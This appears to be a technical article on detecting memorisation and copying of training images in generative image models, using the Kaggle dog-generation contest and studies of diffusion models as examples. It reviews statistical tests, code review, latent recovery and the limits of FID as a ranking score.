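Ninety-four copies are less than 1% of a 10,000-picture entry, too few to improve the FID much. Holding back a tenth of the photographs is therefore enough to catch near-exact copying that would improve the score much, and it leaves honest entrants most of their training data. The test also works on the uploaded pictures alone, whereas the critic-based score needs millions of new ones.

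### Naming the copied images

The swap test evaluates an entry as a whole. Majhi and Bagchi test each training image separately to identify which ones a model reproduces. They applied this method to Stable Diffusion, using 61 images that earlier researchers had caught it copying.

For each image, they generated pictures from prompts that trigger the copying and took the median SSCD similarity between those pictures and the image. They did the same for 300 control images that the model had not memorised, using each image's own caption and 12 generated pictures. An image's p-value is its rank among the controls:

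$$p_i=\frac{1+\#\{\text{controls with at least the same similarity}\}}{1+300}$$

They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest of the 61 p-values is at most $0.05k/61$, and certifies the $k$ images with the smallest p-values as copied. If the controls are a fair comparison, on average at most 5% of the certified images are mistakes. The procedure certified 36 of the 61 images.

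The test's results depend heavily on the choice of controls. Majhi and Bagchi first ranked each image against random other images by similarity to pictures generated from its caption. This falsely flagged 596 of the 2,365 images that the model had not memorised, because a picture made from an image's caption resembles that image more than a random one even without copying. They also tried building the comparison from one picture for each of many different captions. That understated the natural variation between images by a factor of three and certified 47 images, some without justification.

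A fixed cut-off did reasonably well here. Counting an image as copied if any generated picture had a similarity above 0.5 flagged 39 of the 61, and only one of 2,365 control pictures. The fixed rule uses the best match and the first audit uses the typical one, so they find different images. When Majhi and Bagchi calibrated the best match against controls too, they certified about 46. Fixed rules are still in use. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, published in November 2026, counts copies of 4,096 training faces by the one-third distance rule, with no held-out images to show how often the rule would flag a picture the model had not trained on.

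In a contest without prompts, the held-out photographs could serve as the controls. The organiser would find each training photograph's highest similarity to any generated picture and rank it against the corresponding scores for the held-out photographs. If a tenth of the 20,579 dogs were held out, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/2,059, and the procedure could certify copying only if at least 180 training photographs had that p-value. An entry built on copying would easily reach that number, but a model that copied a few dozen photographs would not, even though the swap test might already have flagged it.

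Near-duplicates in the training set can also prevent a test from identifying which images were copied. Majhi and Bagchi matched prompts for Stable Diffusion 2 to 164 source images, many of them product photographs of the same room with different flooring. Their test certified none of the 164 as copied, although 1,184 of 1,576 generated pictures closely matched some image in the collection. The model had memorised the room, but the floor it generated usually came from a different photograph than the one matched to the prompt.

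## Reading the code and probing the generator

Testing the pictures leaves some doubt about how an entrant made them, but reading the entrant's program usually removes that doubt. Kaggle ran every entry on its own servers, so the organisers already had the programs, and they read code before awarding prizes.

### Kaggle's review

The organisers had two weeks for the review and wanted no copiers in the top 100, because those teams received medals. Bai and colleagues report that the memorisation penalty wrongly hit some honest models, whose entrants could submit a rebuttal. It also missed some copiers whose pictures were far enough from the training set, and the organisers had to find these by reading the code.

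This arrangement makes sense because an honest entrant has good reason to complain about a wrong penalty, while a copier who escaped one will keep quiet. The organisers announced the procedure during the contest and again after it closed. They don't report how many rebuttals they received or accepted, so outsiders can't tell how often the penalty was applied to honest work.

Reading the code was slow, even though the automatic screen had cut the time to about a fifth. Bai and colleagues write that it took expert knowledge of generative modelling and that raters unfamiliar with machine learning could not have done it. The top 100 teams could have up to 200 final submissions between them, or about 14 a day for two weeks. Each disqualification also moves another team into the top 100, and someone then has to read its code. If half of the leading teams were copiers, filling 100 places would require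 reading code from about 200 teams.

The organisers released hand labels for the top 1,000 submissions, and these are the best record of what entrants did. Bai and colleagues do not say whether two people ever labelled the same program independently, so the number of doubtful labels is unknown.

### What to look for in the code

A reviewer can start at the line that saves the images and work backwards to find what produced them and what inputs it used, then read the training code. The reviewer can ask five questions based on how the copying strategies work, but for each one, the suspicious answer is also true of some legitimate programs.

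| Question | Answer that suggests copying | Honest program with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the seeds for the submitted pictures come from? | A stored list, one-hot vectors or an encoder | One that stores the random seeds of its best pictures |
| Do training images reach the generation step? | Yes | One that compares finished pictures with the training set to discard near-copies |
| Does the discriminator ever receive generated images? | No | A VAE or diffusion model, which has no discriminator |
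| Is the number of possible outputs finite? | Yes, one for each stored seed | One that fixes its random numbers so that others can repeat the run |
| Does the loss compare an output with one particular training image? | Yes | A VAE, a diffusion model or GLO |

GLO (Generative Latent Optimization), the last example in the table, shows why the loss alone cannot settle a case. GLO pairs each training image $x_i$ with a random vector $z_i$ before training begins, and then trains the generator to minimise

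$$\sum_i \lVert G(z_i)-x_i\rVert_2^2$$

A lookup model that takes random vectors instead of one-hot inputs has exactly the same loss as GLO. An honest GLO user generates pictures from new vectors, while a copier reuses the vectors that were paired with the training images. The reviewer therefore has to find the line of code that supplies the vectors for the submitted images.

Diffusion models need the same care. Their training also compares each output with one photograph, but generation should start from pure noise. A program that instead added a little noise to a training photograph and then removed it would return a near-copy, much as an autoencoder does.

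Reviewers can use the code of yabea, the runner-up, as an example of ordinary GAN code. It updated the generator and discriminator equally often and drew random seeds. It also used two techniques that could puzzle a newcomer but don't copy training images. First, a second generator, whose weights were a running average of the first one's during training, produced the final pictures. This made the results more stable and lowered the FID by about 5. Second, the code used truncation, which keeps the random numbers in a seed away from extreme values.

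The next table gives the code that settles the matter for each strategy.

| Strategy | Code that settles it |
|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | The save command receives a photograph from the training folder, perhaps resized |
| Altered copies | The save command receives a photograph that has only gone through cropping, warping, blending or added noise |
| Lookup model | The loss pairs input $i$ with training image $i$, and the generation step reuses the same inputs |
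| Autoencoder or VAE reconstruction | The decoder's input in the generation step comes from the encoder |
| Memorisation GAN | The discriminator's update uses only real images, its weights then stay fixed, and the generator's seeds come from a fixed list |

The memorisation GAN's code needs the closest reading because its generation step takes no photographs as input, its loss does not have to compare outputs directly with photographs, and the evidence is spread over three places. The fixed-seed GANs that Yazici and colleagues trained would be even harder to identify from code, because only the list of seeds is unusual.

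An entrant using a VAE can hide the single line that encodes the training photographs as seeds by running it early in the program, saving the results under a name such as "noise", and loading them hours later. The reviewer therefore has to trace the seeds back to where the program first computes them.

The organiser can avoid reading some of the code by letting the program finish training, removing its access to the photographs (including any it holds in memory), and then running the generation step. Programs that copy or encode photographs during generation will fail, but lookup models, memorisation GANs and programs with stored codes will still run.

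### Fresh seeds, in-between seeds and new training data

If the code remains ambiguous, the organiser can test the trained generator, most simply by drawing 10,000 fresh random seeds and comparing the resulting pictures with the submitted ones. A legitimate generator should give about the same FID and memorisation distance for both sets. A generator that has learned to copy only on a fixed list of seeds will produce something else from fresh ones, as the ring experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues showed. A VAE entry built on encoded photographs will produce legitimate pictures from fresh seeds, but they will lie farther from the training set than the submitted ones.

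A somewhat worse FID for the fresh pictures is weak evidence of copying by itself, because the entrant may have submitted only the best pictures. It is harder to explain innocently why the fresh pictures would be much farther from the training set than the submitted ones. The organiser should also check the fresh pictures for copies of training images, because a generator that copies on every seed would show no difference between the two sets.

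Moving gradually from one seed to another gives a different kind of evidence. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) treats sharp transitions between images as a sign of memorisation. The images from the paper's GAN, trained on about three million photographs of bedrooms, changed smoothly. In one sequence, a room without a window slowly gained a very large one.

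Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, looked for the same abrupt switches. They found the seeds that best reproduced two training examples, moved in a straight line from one seed to the other, and saw the output change steadily.

A one-layer lookup model would also change steadily, although it only stores copies. Halfway between the inputs for photographs $i$ and $j$, its output is

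$$\tfrac12(e_i+e_j)\,W=\tfrac12(x_i+x_j)$$

which is a double exposure of two dogs. No new dog appears. A reviewer should therefore look at the pictures along the path, and not only at how evenly they change. Good pictures along the path don't clear an entry either, because a generator can copy on the listed seeds and still make plausible dogs between them.

Retraining the program on different photographs takes more computing time but is a more direct test. The organiser randomly divides a collection of dog photographs into two halves and trains the program once on each. A program that copies will produce pictures clearly closer to the half it was trained on, while one that does not should produce pictures nearly as close to the other half. Under Kaggle's rules, training one submission from each of the top 100 teams twice would take up to 1,800 hours of processor time, or seven and a half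 days on ten processors.

Random noise makes an even stricter training set for this purpose. Two unrelated pictures of uniform noise differ by about 104 of 255 brightness levels at a typical colour value, while a copy is almost identical to its source. A generator that hasn't memorised its training set might return new noise or plain grey, but it could not match a particular noise picture by chance. A lookup model with enough weights would return the training pictures exactly. The test would miss an autoencoder with a short code, because noise has no structure to compress and the reconstructions would be mostly grey.

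### Latent recovery

Hyland and colleagues also searched for seeds to test statistically whether a generator could reproduce training examples better than unseen ones. They searched for the closest output directly because random sampling could take a huge number of samples to produce a close match.

Ryan Webster and colleagues developed this idea for images in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019. For a target image $y$, the search looks for the seed

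$$z^*(y)=\arg\min_z\ \lVert G(z)-y\rVert_2^2$$

It starts from some seed, measures how each number in the seed affects the error, adjusts the seed to reduce the error, and repeats. About 50 rounds were enough with the optimiser they chose. They did this for training images and for held-out images, took the median error of each group, and computed

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{median error (held-out)}-\text{median error (training)}}{\text{median error (held-out)}}$$

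A gap near zero means the generator reproduces training and held-out images equally well, and a gap near 100% means it reproduces training images almost perfectly but not others. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. At every error value, this test compares the share of training images with errors below it to the share of held-out images with errors below it, and takes the largest difference. They counted a p-value under 1% as overfitting.

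They compared GANs with GLO, plain autoencoders and a hybrid they call AEGAN, which adds a GAN's adversarial loss to an autoencoder's reconstruction loss. For the autoencoders and the hybrid, they used the encoder to find the seed instead of searching for it. The table gives some results on photographs of celebrity faces. PGGAN is a GAN that learns small pictures first, then larger ones.

| Model | Training images | Median error, training | Median error, held-out | Gap | Overfitting detected |
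|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 1.8% | no |
| PGGAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2.2% | no |
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 97.0% | yes |
| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 17.5% | yes |
| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 3.7% | no |
| AEGAN | 1,024 | 0.0852 | 0.1160 | 26.8% | yes |
| AEGAN | 8,192 | 0.0742 | 0.0884 | 16.1% | yes |
| AEGAN | 26,000 | 0.0996 | 0.1010 | 1.9% | no |

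Webster and colleagues conclude that GANs trained on a purely adversarial loss generalise well, while those trained on a hybrid loss memorise. They give the plausible explanation that a reconstruction loss ties each seed to one image.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the contrast is due at least as much to the number of training images as to the loss. The pure GANs were trained only on large collections, because attempts to get good GANs from small ones failed. GLO and the hybrid also passed the test when trained on the same 26,000 faces.

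Later work confirms that pure GANs memorise small training sets. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether generated faces alone could reveal which photographs two GANs had trained on. With up to 512 training images, the AUC was above 0.95, close to perfect. *When do GANs replicate?* (Feng, 2022) found that the share of BigGAN and StyleGAN2 images that are copies falls exponentially as the training set becomes larger and more complex.

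#### Where the search fails

A small gap is reassuring only if the search works. Webster and colleagues checked this by searching for pictures the generator had made itself, for which a perfect seed must exist. For PGGAN, the median error on these pictures was still 0.0178, about half the error on training photographs, so a weak tendency to memorise could have gone unnoticed. The search failed for DCGAN on photographs of bedrooms, with a median error of 0.0703 on the generator's own pictures and 0.0706 on training photographs. The absence of a gap there is therefore not evidence for or against memorisation. More rounds and several starting points improve the search but require more computation.

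An invertible generator has a seed for every possible image, so its reconstruction error is zero for training and held-out images alike and can't be used to detect memorisation. Diffusion models may cause a similar problem, because their starting noise has as many numbers as the picture.

For a one-layer lookup model, the search must be restricted to certain inputs. If the inputs could be any real numbers, the search could combine thousands of stored photographs into a close match for almost any dog. Restricting the inputs to one-hot vectors limits the search to the training images. For generators that take ordinary random seeds, Chen and colleagues add an error term that penalises seeds far from the seed distribution used in training.

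Autoencoder reconstruction can pass the latent recovery test even when every submitted picture is a copy, because a well-trained decoder reconstructs unseen dog pictures as accurately as those in the training set. Only inspecting the code or the stored seeds will reveal the copying.

#### Correcting for easy pictures

Some pictures are easy to reproduce whether or not a generator trained on them. A face against a plain wall is an example. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a reference generator trained on other images. They reconstruct each picture $x$ with both generators and subtract the errors:

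$$L_{\text{cal}}(x)=L(x,\text{entry})-L(x,\text{reference})$$

Suppose the entry and the reference both reproduce the plain face with an error of 0.02. The difference is zero, so the low error is not evidence that the entry trained on that picture. If a cluttered picture has an error of 0.05 with the entry and 0.09 with the reference, the difference is −0.04, which suggests that the entry trained on it. This correction improved detection in every setting tested, and for one hybrid of a VAE and a GAN it raised the AUC by 0.2. A contest organiser who has the code can get a well-matched reference by training the entrant's own program on held-out photographs.

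### What an images-only benchmark cannot run

Many benchmark organisers receive only a folder of images. Chen and colleagues sort tests of this kind by what the tester can access, and organisers can use the same order.

| What the organiser has | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| The uploaded pictures | Distances to the training set, comparisons with held-out images, and a search of the upload for the closest match to each photograph |
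| A way to request more pictures | A comparison of new pictures with the uploaded ones |
| Control over the seeds | Fresh seeds of the organiser's choice, paths between seeds, and slow latent recovery by trial and error |
| The generator's weights | Fast latent recovery |
| The training code and a place to run it | The code checklist and retraining on other images |

An images-only benchmark is limited to the first row, but it can still run a crude version of latent recovery by finding the uploaded picture closest to each training and held-out photograph. This works well when the training set is small. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 20,000 faces, it did barely better than guessing against DCGAN and the VAE–GAN hybrid, perhaps because those models made poor pictures. Access to the weights raised the AUC by at least 0.03 for each model, and searching with it took much less computing than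 searching with control of the seeds alone.

The discriminator could provide another test, because a memorisation GAN's discriminator should score training photographs as more likely to be real than held-out ones. Entrants normally discard the discriminator after training, but an organiser who can rerun the code can keep it. Ordinary discriminators also overfit somewhat, so a difference in scores is a reason to read the code but doesn't prove copying.

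A benchmark that accepts uploaded pictures can require the programs, weights and seeds of the few entries near the top before confirming their places, and then run each program to check that it reproduces the uploaded pictures. Without this check, an entrant could upload copies of training images and submit a legitimate GAN as their supposed source. The organiser should allow tiny differences in colour, because graphics processors do not always give identical results on every run.

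## Memorisation that nobody intended

An ordinary model's outputs can move closer to its training images as it trains, even when the entrant does not intend to copy, and the usual scores would improve as a result. Bai and colleagues looked for this among 500 Kaggle entries that they had labelled as legitimate after reading the code.

### The correlation among legitimate Kaggle entries

Among legitimate entries, those with better (lower) FIDs tended to have pictures closer to the training photographs. The Pearson correlation between FID and memorisation distance was above 0.95 on both leaderboards, where 1 means that all points lie on a rising straight line.

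Bai and colleagues accept that some correlation is normal, because a good model of dogs makes pictures that resemble real dogs. They base their argument on the top 100 submissions, where people could barely see any difference in quality but the correlation was still high (they don't give its value). They argue that a fair quality score should not depend on distance to the training set in such a group. They conclude that unintentional memorisation is a serious and common problem in popular generative models.

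But a correlation this strong can arise without any copying. Suppose every real photograph has the value 0 on one feature, and a generator that is otherwise perfect gives all its pictures the value $e$. This flaw adds $e^2$ to the FID and to the squared distance between each generated picture and every real photograph, including those outside the training set. The table shows three such generators, for a collection in which a new photograph has a squared distance of 4 from its nearest training photograph.

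| Flaw $e$ | FID | Squared distance to the training set | Squared distance to held-out photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

None of the generators here copies, yet FID and squared distance have a correlation of exactly 1. The relation would be less exact in the contest, which used cosine distance. A copier would show up in the last column because its pictures would be closer to the training photographs than to the held-out ones. The Kaggle study doesn't include this comparison.

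The argument about the top 100 has a similar weakness. Noise too faint for people to see raises FID and can also move a picture's features away from those of every real photograph. Each leaderboard computed both numbers with the same feature network, so flaws that only that network detects could produce the correlation.

Anyone could still run the missing comparison, because the organisers released the submitted pictures. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, and the contest used only about 170 per breed. If the contest's photographs were chosen at random from ImageNet's, the rest could serve as held-out images. A swap test would also be needed, because a model whose images cluster in the middle of the distribution can produce pictures close to the training set without copying it.

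Most of the successful honest entries were GANs with random seeds. Based on the estimate from the ring experiment, these GANs could hardly have memorised the training set in nine hours, so widespread outright copying among them is unlikely.

### Memorization rejection

In a 2022 follow-up, Bai and colleagues made the kind of comparison that the Kaggle study lacked. They trained BigGAN on CIFAR-10 and measured how far its pictures were from their nearest training images. They took the same measurement for CIFAR10.1, a newer set of photographs that other researchers had gathered by repeating CIFAR-10's collection procedure. BigGAN's pictures were closer to the training set than these unseen photographs were.

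The proposed remedy, memorization rejection, changes one step of GAN training. Before each generator update, the program generates a picture and measures its distance to the nearest training image in Inception's feature space. If the distance is below a threshold, the program discards the picture and tries a new seed, so the generator is updated only on pictures that aren't already very close to a training image. The discriminator still receives every generated picture. This roughly doubles the training time.

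The method relies on what Bai and colleagues saw when they sorted BigGAN's horse pictures by distance. Closer pictures generally looked better, but the researchers saw no difference in quality among the closest fifth, so moving those pictures still closer had no visible benefit.

With a threshold of 0.13, the data-copying score $C_T$ moved towards zero and FID did not get worse. With 0.16, FID got worse and $C_T$ was still slightly negative. The suggested starting threshold for other datasets is the average distance between a training image and its nearest neighbour in the training set, which is 0.15 for CIFAR-10. $C_T$ also improved under other feature networks, so the improvement did not come only from exploiting Inception's features.

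Up to a threshold of 0.13, the researchers increased the distance between generated pictures and the training set without worsening FID. The Kaggle correlation therefore doesn't mean that a better FID requires pictures closer to the training set. An honest entrant can probably submit pictures somewhat further from the training set without dropping in the ranking.

The follow-up is weaker evidence that BigGAN copies. CIFAR10.1's creators inspected the ten nearest neighbours of candidate photographs and removed near-duplicates by hand. Nobody had cleaned the training set in the same way, so CIFAR10.1 lies farther from it than a random sample of similar photographs would, and even a perfect model's images could look too close to the training set by comparison. Bai and colleagues chose CIFAR10.1 as a stricter standard, and $C_T$ was less negative when they used CIFAR-10's own test images.

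The study also compared three GANs of increasing complexity. The more complex ones had better FIDs and more negative $C_T$ values, which repeats the Kaggle pattern, this time with a held-out group. The most negative value came from BigGAN with data augmentation, a technique that stops the discriminator from overfitting. Augmentation in honest training code therefore doesn't prevent a model's images from being close to the training set. Since $C_T$ also turns negative when a model favours typical pictures, these values do not show how much any of the three copied.

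### How many training images prevent copying

Diffusion models provide much clearer evidence of unintended copying, because researchers have counted the copies one by one. Majhi and Bagchi compared 29 generators, including small diffusion models with 3.9 million weights each, trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. The table gives their counts of near-duplicates for training sets ranging from 1% of CIFAR-10 to all of it.

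| Training images | Training steps | Copies among 500 pictures | Different images copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 24 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing in this training was designed to copy, yet four in five generated pictures were copies when the model was trained on 200 images. With 1,000 training images, copying almost stopped. Repeat runs gave similar counts (394 copies with 200 training images and 6 with 1,000). Training three times as long on 1,000 images brought some of the copying back.

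The zero in the last row rules out heavy copying but not a low rate. Majhi and Bagchi compared the pictures with at most 2,000 training images, 4% of the full set. If 15% of the pictures had been copies spread evenly over the 50,000 training images, only about three on average would have matched an image in that 4%, and there would still have been about a 5% chance of finding none.

Models copy some training images more readily than others. Two models trained on the same 200 images from different random starting weights both copied 109 of them, against 83 expected by chance. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found in artificial data that models reproduce the most typical training examples first. This makes copies harder to catch when screening a leaderboard, because a typical picture has many real lookalikes.

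### Why longer training leads to copying

A diffusion model's training objective, like a GAN's, is best satisfied by copying. Suppose the program adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a random training image and gets $x$. The guess at the clean image with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted average of all the training images $x_i$:

$$\hat x=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

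For example, suppose the training set is two one-number "images", −1 and +1, and the noisy value is 0.3. When the noise is high ($\sigma=1$), the best guess is 0.29, a blend of the two. When the noise is low ($\sigma=0.2$), the weight of +1 is 0.9999997, so the best guess is practically +1. Generation ends at low noise, so a model that always made the best guess would finish on a training image every time.

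Real models usually stop short of the optimum. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long models train before they start copying. They trained a network of about 4 million weights on greyscale 32-by-32 face photographs, with training sets from 128 to 32,768 images. FID against test images reached its best value after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying, as counted by the one-third distance rule, began later, after about 300 steps per training image.

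At that rate, copying starts after about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and about 10 million for 32,768. With fewer than roughly 330 images, copying starts before the pictures are good, so no stopping time gives good new pictures. The longer run by Majhi and Bagchi fits the rate well, with some copies after 300,000 steps on 1,000 images. Their 500-image model fits less well, because a fifth of its pictures were copies after 100,000 steps, when copying should not have started until 150,000. The figure of 300 steps per image evidently depends on the data and the training settings.

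The proportional relationship itself has more support. Marion and Wu note that Favero and colleagues found it independently. Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying in proportion even when every step used the whole set, so that all models had seen each image equally often. The delay therefore can't be explained by models seeing each image less often in larger sets. Their explanation is that networks learn smooth functions first, whereas the optimum for a finite training set is very irregular, with a sharp feature around each image. The smooth part of that optimum is nearly the same for any sample from the distribution.

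Other training choices also move the starting point:

- Doubling the width of the network halved both the time to good pictures and the time to copying.
- A high learning rate can prevent copying altogether, according to work that Marion and Wu cite, because large steps overshoot the narrow optimum.
- Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, reduces copying significantly in studies cited by *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026).
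- Stopping early works in theory too. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds in a simplified network that overfitting does harm but comes late enough to avoid.

An entrant's model can therefore start copying training images just because the entrant used a bigger network or left it training over a weekend. The risk depends mostly on the size of the dataset. At 300 steps per image, copying would start after 384 million steps on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The much wider networks used on ImageNet would start sooner, but they are still unlikely to copy the whole set by accident. With a few hundred or a few thousand images, ordinary training runs are long enough for copying to start.

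### Published rankings on small datasets

Small datasets are common in medicine, where the reference set is often also the training set. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) added an artificial mark to one training image in each of six collections of 28-by-28 medical images, then trained diffusion models on them. They generated 50,000 pictures and counted those that showed both the mark and the rest of the marked image. The last column gives the count expected if a model only copied training images, each equally often.

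| Collection | Training images | FID against training set | FID against test set | Copies of the marked image | Expected from a pure copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 546 | 9.2 | 62.6 | 57 | 91.6 |
| RetinaMNIST | 1,080 | 5.9 | 19.7 | 52 | 46.3 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 4,708 | 9.5 | 28.4 | 2 | 10.6 |
| BloodMNIST | 11,959 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| OrganSMNIST | 13,940 | 19.6 | 19.7 | 0 | 3.6 |
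| ChestMNIST | 78,468 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0 | 0.6 |

The choice of reference set can reverse the ranking of the model in the first row. A rival that made new breast scans with an FID of 40 against both sets would score clearly worse than this model on the training set and clearly better on the test set.

The gap between the two FIDs is an unreliable sign of copying. Dombrowski and Kainz point out that the gap is larger for PneumoniaMNIST than for RetinaMNIST, though the retina model copied far more. Small training and test sets differ from each other by chance, which can produce a gap without copying.

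According to Dombrowski and Kainz, copying stops when a collection reaches about 5,000 images. The evidence is thin because they followed only one marked image per collection. In the pneumonia collection, classifiers counted two copies of the marked image, where a model that only copied would be expected to make 10.6. About a fifth of the generated pneumonia pictures could therefore be copies, or the two could be classifier errors. In the last row, even a model that only copied would probably have produced no copy of the marked image.

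FID is also an unreliable way to rank embryo-image models from different papers. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* reports FIDs from 21.7 to 34.7 against 1,000 separate test images, and an FID of 14.7 between two sets of real embryo images. Earlier papers reported best scores between 10 and 94. According to the study, the lowest may be too optimistic because some researchers scored against their training data. One earlier group trained on only 1,000 images and published no check for copying.

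### What recent papers do about it

The oldest check is a figure that shows generated pictures beside their nearest training images. Bai and colleagues wanted such figures to be mandatory after the Kaggle contest, and these figures are still common. *ROMS-IMLE* has one for celebrity faces, with eight neighbours for each generated face. A figure can reveal blatant copying, but van den Burg and Williams point out that a small selection without copies does not show that the model has memorised nothing. They also found near-copies of training images in the sample figures of several published papers.

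Finding no copies is weaker evidence when fewer pictures are checked. If a researcher checks $n$ random pictures and finds no copies, the true share of copies could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/n}$, with 95% confidence.

| Random pictures checked, no copies found | Share of copies still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

These limits assume that the check recognises every copy. They also assume that the authors sampled the pictures at random, which readers of a figure usually cannot verify.

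The figure in *ROMS-IMLE* covers only the dataset of 30,000 faces. A check on the flower photographs used to develop the method would have been more informative, because there are only about 1,000 of them and copying is a much greater risk. The training method also finds the generated picture nearest to each training image and pulls the two together.

Applying a cut-off on SSCD similarity is better than showing a figure because others can reproduce the resulting number. The embryo researchers' cut-off is more credible than one borrowed from other subjects because they fitted it to their own images. But they checked only 50 pictures for each model and setting. According to the table above, finding no copies in a sample that size would still be consistent with a copy rate of nearly 6%. SSCD compares pictures quickly, so they could have checked thousands in little extra time.

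Distance-ratio rules are usually applied to more pictures. Bonnaire and colleagues applied theirs to 10,000 per model, enough to detect copying at very low rates. A small percentage is hard to interpret without held-out images, but the rule is useful for comparing models trained on the same images. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* uses it to compare five ways to train a diffusion model on small face photographs. GeoReg, the paper's own method, penalises the network's strongest response to small changes in its input.

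| Training method | Share of copies | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.80% | 54.89 |
| Lower learning rate | 6.80% | 52.21 |
| Tikhonov regularisation | 6.50% | 49.03 |
| Ambient-style training | 4.90% | 52.15 |
| GeoReg | 1.56% | 59.77 |

The paper reports both FID and copying, but a ranking by FID alone would put GeoReg, the model with the fewest copies, last. According to the paper, removing exact copies can itself raise FID, even if the pictures are as good and as varied as before. This probably accounts for part of GeoReg's higher FID. But the three other methods also reduced copying and got better FIDs than standard training, so GeoReg may also have made the pictures slightly worse.

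Some papers now use other measures alongside FID. Choosing models by FID and SSCD together, as the embryo researchers did, discourages copying. *ROMS-IMLE* instead adds precision and recall, which do not discourage it. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside a ball around any real image, where each ball reaches to that image's third-nearest real neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around generated images. A copied image sits at the centre of a ball, so an entry that reproduces the whole reference set gets a perfect 1 on both.

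On CIFAR-10, *ROMS-IMLE* reports a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 for the best competing methods. Its FID of 3.93 is worse than the leader's 2.87. The paper takes strong precision and recall with a competitive FID as evidence that its pictures are realistic and varied. This may well be right, but copying would also raise precision and recall, and only a search for copies among the CIFAR-10 pictures could rule out copying.
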